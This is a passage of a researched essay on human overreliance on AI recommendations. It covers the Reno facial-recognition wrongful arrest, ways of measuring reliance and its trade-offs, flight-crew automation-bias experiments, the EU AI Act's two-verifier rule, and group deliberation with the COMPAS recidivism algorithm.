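# Deliberation structures that reduce overreliance on AI recommendations

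## What overreliance is and how a remedy is scored

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right. People who work with AI advice make both mistakes. A deliberation structure is a way of organizing a decision so that people weigh a recommendation before they act on it. Examples include a second reader, an appointed critic, and a rule that the person answers before seeing the AI's answer.

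An arrest in Nevada shows the problem. In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno stopped Jason Killinger on his way out because the casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the property. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driver's licence with his photograph, that showed a different name from the banned man's. The responding police officer, Richard Jager, phoned a sergeant about the conflict, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and identify him by his fingerprints. Jager's theory was that Killinger had help from inside the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In the bodycam recording, quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager explains that the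 software "says it's a 100% match". According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified at a deposition in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because such a match needed corroboration and there was none. The casino has settled. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reported that the case against the police was still going in October 2026.

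Killinger had evidence against the match in his pocket, and the officer asked for a second opinion, but neither corrected the wrong recommendation. Reno's police had no policy on facial recognition, but having one may not be enough. The complaint in another wrongful-arrest suit says that police rules in Florence, Kentucky, treat a face match only as a lead, and it accuses a detective of relying on the match alone. A federal judge let that suit proceed in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

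### The terms

Overreliance is measured as the fraction of wrong AI recommendations that people accept, and underreliance as the fraction of right recommendations they do not follow. Reliance is appropriate when both are low. Complementary performance is a stronger result, in which a person with an AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone.

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide its results into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where someone misses an event because the machine raised no alert. A count of accepted wrong recommendations can also include cases without this bias, since a person may work through a hard case independently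 and still accept the machine's mistake because it is plausible.

Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. People can think highly of a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

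### The usual experiment

Measuring overreliance requires knowing when the AI was wrong, so researchers choose cases with known answers. They give the cases to people with and without the AI's advice, add a remedy for some of those who get the advice, and compare the answers.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, ran a typical experiment. Lay participants looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them melanomas and 12 harmless moles. A trained image classifier was right about 12 of the 15 lesions, ten moles and two melanomas. Each participant answered, saw the classifier's suggestion, and answered again. An ideal participant would have accepted the 12 correct suggestions and rejected the three wrong ones.

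When a participant sees only three wrong suggestions, accepting one more of them raises measured overreliance by 33 points, while rejecting one more right suggestion raises underreliance by about 8. Estimates of overreliance are therefore noisy, and researchers need many participants to steady them. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, which lets the experimenter choose exactly which suggestions are wrong.

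Twenty of the 22 also asked for a first answer before showing the advice, at least in part of the study. This lets researchers see how the advice influenced people, but it also changes the situation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output arrives, and that people may anchor on their first answer. Asking people to commit first is also one of the remedies researchers want to test, so an experiment that asks everyone for a first answer has already given everyone part of the treatment.

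### What agreement with the AI cannot show

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the AI's, but it is a poor measure of influence because people can reach the same answer on their own. Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and are just as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong. In those cases, they will match the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time without seeing it. If people who see the advice match it 45% of the time in those cases, the advice accounts for 15 points and ordinary human error for the other 30.

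A group that never sees the advice supplies this baseline. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used such a group in tests on predicting people's incomes and reoffending, and measured how often unaided participants gave the same wrong answers as the AI. A method for choosing which pieces of AI-written analysis to show reduced agreement with wrong recommendations to below this unaided level. Raw agreement rates would have shown the reduction, but not that agreement had fallen below the level expected if the advice had no influence.

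Where the experimenter has a first answer, switching is more informative. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It leaves out the cases where person and AI agreed from the start, since, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from those. What remains is four outcomes:

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI |
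|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance in the strict sense |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which people kept their right answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which they gave up their wrong answer. Higher is better for both. A switch fraction alone combines the rows, so it can show that people changed their answers after advice, but not whether they changed them for the better.

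For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, the distance a person moved towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and like the switch fraction, it does not show whether the advice deserved to be followed to that degree.

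The broad definition of overreliance, which counts every accepted wrong recommendation, remains the most useful for judging a remedy. It doesn't require people to answer before seeing the advice, so it suits decisions where they see the advice immediately. Each case it counts is also a wrong decision, so it relates directly to accuracy. Its weakness is the baseline problem: it includes errors people would have made without the advice. Comparing randomly assigned groups largely removes this problem, because both groups should make such errors at about the same rate, so a difference between them comes from the remedy.

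### The price of scepticism

With two possible answers, a final decision is right in exactly two situations. Either the AI was right and the person followed it, or the AI was wrong and the person overrode it. Schoeffer and colleagues build their analysis on this sum. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *u* for underreliance and *o* for overreliance. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow it in 1 − *u* of those. It is wrong in a share 1 − *a*, and people reject it in 1 − *o* of those. So:

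accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Now add a remedy that makes people more sceptical. Each point it takes off overreliance raises accuracy by (1 − *a*) points. Each point it adds to underreliance lowers accuracy by *a* points. The remedy breaks even when the two effects cancel, which happens when

points of overreliance removed / points of underreliance added = a / (1 − a)

The break-even ratio is the AI's accuracy divided by its error rate. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. It rises to 3 at 75% accuracy and 9 at 90%.

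A remedy that cuts overreliance from 50% to 30% but raises underreliance from 10% to 20% removes two percentage points of overreliance for each point of underreliance it adds. It would look like a clear success if only the drop in overreliance were reported.

| AI's accuracy | Break-even ratio | Accuracy without the remedy | Accuracy with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 74% | 76% | +2 points |
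| 75% | 3 | 80% | 77.5% | −2.5 points |
| 90% | 9 | 86% | 79% | −7 points |

The people behave identically in all three rows. The remedy helps with the weak AI because there are many mistakes to catch, but the strong AI makes few mistakes and gives much more good advice that people could wrongly reject. In practice behaviour would shift too, since people tend to rely more on systems that have served them well, but the remedy's net effect would still depend on the AI's accuracy. A laboratory result therefore does not automatically carry over to a product. A design that passes its test with a 75% AI needs a ratio above 19 when the deployed system is right 95% of the time.

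*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found this trade-off when it compared several roles for an AI adviser. A devil's advocate, an AI that argues against a position, lowered overreliance but raised underreliance with both strong and weak underlying AIs. Whether it was worth having depends on the size of the two changes and on *a*.

For the same reason, a study that reports only overreliance cannot show whether a design helps. Switching the AI off reduces overreliance to zero, and so does telling people to reject every recommendation, which leaves them with an accuracy of 1 − *a*. Yet in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, though some of the others used the relative measures, which capture similar information.

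Reporting only accuracy has the opposite problem, because accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse. On a task with two options, people who cannot tell good advice from bad, and who follow a 75% accurate AI at random six times in ten, score 55%. If they are persuaded to follow it eight times in ten, still at random, they score 65%. Accuracy has risen by ten points and overreliance by twenty, but nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against interpreting a gain in accuracy as that kind of improvement.

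The overall rate at which people follow an AI's recommendations also reveals little about whether they rely on it appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only its correct recommendations.

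The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. If accepting a wrong recommendation does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even ratio falls to a/((1 − a)*c*). At 90% accuracy and *c* = 9, it is 1 instead of 9. Wrongly jailing a man is worse than letting a trespasser leave a casino, so a good deal of extra scepticism would have done comparatively little harm in Reno. With more than two possible answers, the ratio rises, because a person who rejects a wrong recommendation may still pick another wrong answer. The formula also leaves out delay and effort.

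### Following too much, or following at the wrong moments

A deeper objection is that, under the standard definition of appropriate reliance, each acceptance is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and no one can detect when it is wrong. Following it every time is then the best policy available to most people, but the definition counts that policy as 100% overreliance.

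Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have followed it more. But when researchers count the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. Both can be true at once. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and people reject 5% of its correct advice and accept 80% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 87.5%, with 8 points lost by accepting wrong advice and 4.5 by rejecting correct advice, yet they would have scored 90% by always following the AI.

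Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. They treat the person's own first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and look only at cases where these differ. The highest attainable score is that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each source is to be right on each case. They then calculate what this decision-maker would score if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

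Someone who misjudges how good the AI is may only need to be told its accuracy. Someone who has the right general impression but doesn't look closely at each case needs a reason to look. For this second problem, Guo and colleagues suggest better incentives, clearer displays or cognitive forcing functions (steps that interrupt quick acceptance). A remedy that only makes people warier changes how often they follow the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong. With a strong AI, that kind of remedy will nearly always fail the break-even test.

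### People with AI against the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measures how well people do with AI advice when nobody has taken special care over the design. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them from before generative AI was in wide use, and expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, the kind that concerns overreliance. Content-creation tasks showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Relative skill mattered most. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell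 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Two tasks from one of those experiments, both using an AI that was 73% accurate, illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, barely better than chance, and with the AI they reached 69%, so their overrides did more harm than good. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The break-even ratio for a 73% accurate AI on a two-option question is 2.7, which means that to beat the AI, people must reject its wrong advice at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they reject its right advice. The participants judging hotel reviews fell short of that ratio.

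The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. In the October 2026 run, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither average can be used to predict how a particular design will perform. Still, both analyses found the shortfall, despite the change in technology. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI tended to do better, though this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

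Designers have tried several ways to close the gap. Some add people, either a second checker or a group, and some have a person or an AI argue the other side. Others require the user to pause or make an initial judgement, make the advice easier to check, or have the user argue with an AI or watch two AIs debate.

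## Two-person checks in flight crews and in EU law

In a NASA-funded study in the 1990s, the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two people in a simulated cockpit would catch more of an automated adviser's failures than one person would. Pairs did not do measurably better. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires two people to confirm certain face matches. They must check separately, whereas the simulator crews watched one screen together.

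### The simulator task

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a computer screen with four parts. In one, participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Another showed gauges, and participants had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone. The third showed a map, and they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint. The fourth displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which reported these events and gave instructions for responding.

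The experimenters warned participants that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who doubted a directive could check it by glancing at the same screen, which is easier than checking most real recommendations.

In the first study, 80 students each dealt with 100 events over eight short flights, and half of the students had the aid. The aid handled 88 events correctly. It failed to announce six, which allowed omission errors, and gave wrong directives on another six, which allowed commission errors. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, an overreliance rate of 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

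The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the students without it. They got about 11 more right than the unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If they had matched the unaided students on those 12, they would have scored almost 95. Their actual score was about the same as the aid would have got by itself.

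The students estimated afterwards that about 82% of the aid's directives had been right, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid, so blind faith in it doesn't explain why they followed its mistakes. This fits the distinction that Guo and colleagues draw between following an AI too often and following it in the wrong cases.

### Two people at one display

The crew study used 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Each crew flew four flights with the aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In a pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

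The experimenters tested two other remedies at the same time. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive, and each crew received one of three kinds of training. The study covered every combination of crew size, prompt and training.

| Training | What crews learned | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
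| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Automation bias | People tend to over-rely on such aids, and make omission and commission errors; crews must check every directive | 2.59 |

Across all crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

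With 48 crews on each side, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and single operators, but the overall spread of scores suggests that the study would usually have detected a difference of one event out of six, and would often have missed a difference of half an event. People missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If the two members of a pair had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. A study of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large, so the co-pilots' contribution was well short of a fully independent second check.

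One possible cause is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. The flash-watching task resembles what the simulator crews were doing. Each crew member can reasonably assume that the other is watching, which can leave nobody watching.

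The aid may have had a similar effect even on operators working without a co-pilot. In the first study, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. If the aid did have this effect, a single operator was already sharing the job with it, and the co-pilot was a third participant. The correlation doesn't establish which came first, since students who had often followed the aid may have described their behaviour that way afterwards.

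A simpler explanation is that co-pilots weren't looking at the gauges while they did the multiplication problems, however responsible they felt. Real co-pilots have other work too, so the design was realistic, but the study did not test what a dedicated checker would have achieved.

It is also unclear what a dedicated checker would have needed to do. Skitka separates two ways of making a commission error: people may act on a directive without looking at the instruments, or they may look, see the conflict, and follow the directive anyway. A second person who looks at the instruments can correct the first mistake, but correcting the second takes someone willing to overrule the aid. In the simulator, the co-pilot had no button to press.

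The researchers also ran a parallel simulation at NASA Ames with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted there. All the crews had two members, so the study shows that trained pairs make these errors, but not whether they make fewer than trained individuals would.

### Orders, warnings and accountability

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the order to check every directive had a significant effect. One weakness of the prompt was that it appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't help crews decide which ones to check.

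Teaching crews about the errors themselves worked better. Crews with that training followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average, against 3.84 after normal training, reducing overreliance from 64% to 43%. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than crews who had only been told to verify, but this smaller difference is less certain. With about 32 crews per group and the spread Skitka reports, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in eight.

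The training did not significantly reduce omission errors, although it included instructions to watch the instruments even when the aid gave no alert. Crews can check a wrong directive when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event. Their only protection is to watch the instruments continuously, which is just as tiring when they know about the problem.

It is also uncertain whether the training passes the break-even test, because the crew study set out to count only omission and commission errors, not rejections of right directives. If the aid's directives were as reliable as in the first study, where 88 of 94 were right, the break-even ratio would be about 15. A rise of only one and a half points in the rejection of right directives would then have cancelled the 21-point fall in overreliance. Crews who responded to the training by checking the gauges need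 not have rejected more right directives, since the gauges would have confirmed them, but crews who simply became warier would have.

Accountability is another common proposal, on the theory that people take more care when they expect to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in 1998 on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. On reanalysing the results, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check things. The experiment gives little reason to think that an employer can make people feel accountable by imposing a reporting line.

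In the same study, pilots describing how they had made their decisions tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A checker's sincere statement that they verified a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk. Under the current wording, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too heavily, a tendency known in the Act as automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

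The training about errors, the only remedy that helped in the simulator, is also the one most like the awareness clause, but the resemblance is loose. The students flew their missions straight after the training, while an overseer may work with a system for years. The clause also does not prescribe any particular training.

The two-person rule, in paragraph 5, covers only remote biometric identification. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and each of them must be competent, trained and authorised to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, the law firm's copy of an explanatory note at the front of the Act, defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database.

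That leaves out many uses of face recognition. Guidance from the European Commission excludes systems that verify a claimed identity, such as those that compare a traveller with their passport photograph. It also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans, on the grounds that people actively step in front of it. A casino that scanned its floor for banned guests would seem to be covered, since the guests do nothing to take part.

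The rule also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. If Jason Killinger had been arrested in a member state, the police might not have needed a second verifier.

The rule also does not apply yet. High-risk obligations of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

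### Whether separate checking avoids the crews' failure

The word "separately" distinguishes the EU rule from the crew study. Two people who must each record a verdict are less able than the crews were to assume that the other is watching. But the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. Another explanatory note, recital 73, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and states that the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden. An organisation could read the article and recital together as permission for an operator to approve a match and pass it to a colleague for a second approval.

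Experiments on face matching suggest that such an arrangement would make the second check much less useful. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, told 376 volunteers that a person or a computer had already decided whether two faces matched, then asked them to rate how similar the faces were. The earlier decision influenced the ratings, and it made no difference whether the volunteers thought it came from a person or a computer. A second verifier who sees "match, confirmed by colleague" is therefore exposed to two such influences, one from the system and one from the colleague.

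Even if neither verifier sees the other's verdict, both know the system's answer from the start, because under Article 14 they are checking an identification it has already made. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how knowing a system's answer affects people working alone. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

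The system's advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below what the system achieved alone. The system was wrong in 774 judgements across all participants, and in 138 of these people switched from a right answer to its wrong one. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 6.7% of cases where they had been definite.

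The faces had disappeared by the time the system's answer arrived, so participants could not look again, whereas a real verifier could. But they had judged the faces before seeing that answer, an advantage that Article 14 does not guarantee. Judging first did not protect them when they were unsure, and poor images make people unsure. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which an algorithm's decision swayed people more when masks covered the faces. A remote system that films people without their cooperation will often produce worse images than passport photos.

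Pooling independent judgments has had better results. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), participants did the same face-matching task three times. Combining one person's repeated answers improved accuracy, and combining different people's answers improved it more. Discussion is less dependable. In an experiment by Dowsett and Burton, summarised in *Let's talk about faces*, working in pairs improved face matching only for people who were initially poor at it.

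Pooling works because different people make different mistakes, so a second verifier may add little if both tend to make the same ones, even when neither influences the other. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms half of the system's false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm a quarter of the false matches. But suppose half the false matches are close lookalikes, which any verifier confirms 90% of the time, and the rest are poor resemblances, which any verifier confirms 10% of the time. Each verifier still confirms half overall, but both now confirm 41%. A system that searches a large database for the most similar face will tend to produce lookalikes when it errs. In most of the experiments, people instead judged whether two given faces matched, which may be an easier task than the one the law covers.

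None of these experiments tested the arrangement in Article 14, in which two people separately review a system's match and both must agree. I think the crew study is still relevant, because a verifier who knows that a colleague will check the same match has a reason to be less careful. The argument for separate checking is that it prevents the two people from influencing each other, but the system still influences both.

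Requiring both verifiers to agree also lets either one block a correct match. Suppose each verifier confirms 60% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Compared with a single verifier, the pair cuts overreliance from 60% to 36% and raises underreliance from 10% to 19%, so the fall is about 2.7 times the rise. If 90% of the system's matches are true, the fall would have to be 9 times the rise to keep accuracy level, and the second verifier lowers accuracy by nearly six points. The rule would then be worthwhile only if acting on a false match did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as missing a true one, as it surely does when the result is a wrongful arrest over a minor offence.

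Even with a good system, however, the share of true matches may be much lower than 90%. If a camera scans 10,000 passers-by, five of whom are on a watchlist, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about ten false matches and at most five true ones. The break-even ratio is then no more than 0.5, so even a second verifier who makes many of the same mistakes as the first can easily improve accuracy.

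## Groups and individuals using a recidivism algorithm

The EU rule keeps its two verifiers apart, whereas juries and committees talk until they settle on one answer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of discussion catches errors, using an algorithm that predicts reoffending. Groups accepted more of its wrong predictions than people working alone did, and also more of its right ones, even though any member of a group might have noticed an error.

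### The experiment

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They predicted whether real criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, would offend again within two years. For each defendant, they saw eight facts, including age, race, criminal record and current charge, along with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to assess defendants. COMPAS scores risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers presented any score of 5 or more as "will reoffend".

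Everyone first practised alone on eight defendants, learning after each one what had happened. COMPAS was right about five of the eight. They then judged six cases without feedback, with a bonus of 40 cents for each right answer. Ninety-three people did these alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, discussed each case in a text chat, and could not move on until every member had chosen the same answer. Both individuals and groups saw the algorithm's prediction from the start.

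| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Underreliance | 37% | 24% |
| Overreliance | 53% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The data are compatible with groups being anywhere from about four points less accurate than individuals to about nine points more accurate.

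Assignment to the individual and group conditions was not fully random. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were originally meant to join a group, but the researchers moved them because no group had formed within five minutes. The researchers had planned groups of three, but 43 of the 92 groups lost a member who quit or stopped responding, which removed some of the least active people from the group condition. Participants in the two conditions had performed similarly on the practice cases, which makes it less likely that these changes produced the result.

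In a pilot study, people who judged the same pool of 30 defendants without COMPAS were right 47.5% of the time and agreed with it 42.3% of the time. COMPAS was right for 56.7% of the defendants. These figures imply a rough baseline in which unaided people would have matched about 44% of its wrong predictions. Individuals who saw the predictions accepted more of the wrong ones (53%), and groups accepted more still (68%). No groups worked without the algorithm, so some of the extra agreement could come from how groups judge defendants in general.

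### Why accuracy hardly changed

Two large shifts in behaviour could nearly cancel out in the accuracy formula. Groups rejected correct predictions 13 percentage points less often than individuals did. COMPAS was right in 56.7% of cases, so this raised accuracy by 13 × 0.567, or 7.4 points. Groups also accepted wrong predictions 15 points more often. These made up the other 43.3% of cases, so this lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The net gain is just under one point. The measured gap was larger, at 2.5 points, because participants saw different sets of six defendants and COMPAS was more accurate on some sets than on others.

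The calculated gain would disappear if accepting a wrong prediction did just 14% more harm than rejecting a right one.

The same behaviour would look like a success with a better algorithm. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time and people accepted and rejected its predictions at the same rates as before, individuals would be right 61.4% of the time and groups 71.6%. That assumption is artificial, and both figures are far below the 90% that anyone could score by always agreeing with the algorithm. If the algorithm were right less than about 54% of the time, groups would do worse than individuals.

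Individuals accepted 63% of the algorithm's correct predictions and 53% of its wrong ones, a gap of ten points. Groups accepted 76% and 68%, a gap of eight. In Guo and colleagues' terms, discussion changed how often people followed the algorithm but did little or nothing to improve their choice of when to follow it.

### How the algorithm settled disagreements

The chat logs provide a possible explanation for this. Each chat opened with an automatic message that repeated the COMPAS prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members formed a view from the defendant's record and then cited the prediction as support. Others used the prediction to end an argument. In one group, a member leaned towards predicting that a car thief would reoffend, and another disagreed. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first member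 conceded.

By a rough calculation, tie-breaking of this kind could account for the whole result. Suppose each group member privately accepted 53% of wrong predictions and 63% of right ones, as the individuals did, and that members' views on a case were unrelated. Suppose also that split groups sided with the algorithm three times in four, whether or not it was right. Groups would then accept 68% of wrong predictions and 76% of right ones, the rates that Chiang and colleagues measured. Real members' views would have been related, since they were reading the same facts, and other processes could produce the same totals. But the match shows that groups could have sided with the algorithm to settle disagreements, without being persuaded of its merits.

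The rules of the experiment encouraged groups to turn to the AI. Every decision had to be unanimous, and in a group of two, no majority can settle a disagreement. A committee that sent its split decisions to another person would have less reason to turn to the AI, though the experiment didn't test this.

Groups did overrule the algorithm when a member had a definite objection. In one chat, a member pointed out that the defendant's only earlier offence was committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed. Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did so, a barely significant difference. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups drift towards the algorithm unless a member has a strong opinion. The same team later tested an AI devil's advocate, which supplies an objection even when no member has one.

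The evidence for diffusion of responsibility, which may have weakened the flight crews in Skitka's simulator, is less clear here. After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart. When a decision had been right, individuals gave themselves 10% more than an equal share of the credit, while group members gave themselves 1% more. Group members also gave the algorithm more credit than individuals did. When a decision had been wrong, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the algorithm or themselves. These ratings are weak evidence of how responsible people felt while they were deciding.

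### Fairness and diverse groups

Groups were more even-handed than individuals, although they relied more on COMPAS, which could have made them less fair. Among the 30 defendants, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11.1% of the White ones. Individuals' accuracy was only 48.4% for Black defendants, about 14 points lower than for White defendants. Groups' accuracy was 56.9% for Black defendants and 58.7% for White defendants.

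Chance alone would produce a difference this large between groups and individuals about three times in a hundred. But the study had three main measures of fairness, and the other two showed no significant difference. Allowing for three tests raises the figure to about eight in a hundred, so the finding is promising, but another experiment would need to confirm it.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at whether grouping people who think differently helped. Days before the main experiment, participants had judged eight defendants without the algorithm. The researchers used these answers to work out how much each person's predictions varied with a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They classed a group as diverse if every pair of its members leaned in broadly opposite directions.

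The 13 diverse groups agreed with COMPAS in 60% of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups agreed in 75%. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate, so they seem to have rejected correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. They also tended to rate a Black defendant as less likely to reoffend than an otherwise identical White defendant. Thirteen groups are too few for firm conclusions, and small groups meet the definition of diversity more easily, because a group of two needs only one pair to disagree, while a group of three needs all three pairs to disagree. Some of the apparent effect of diversity may therefore be due to group size.

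### Second opinions without discussion

Other people can contribute without talking or having to agree. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the answers of one peer, a crowd worker who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers.

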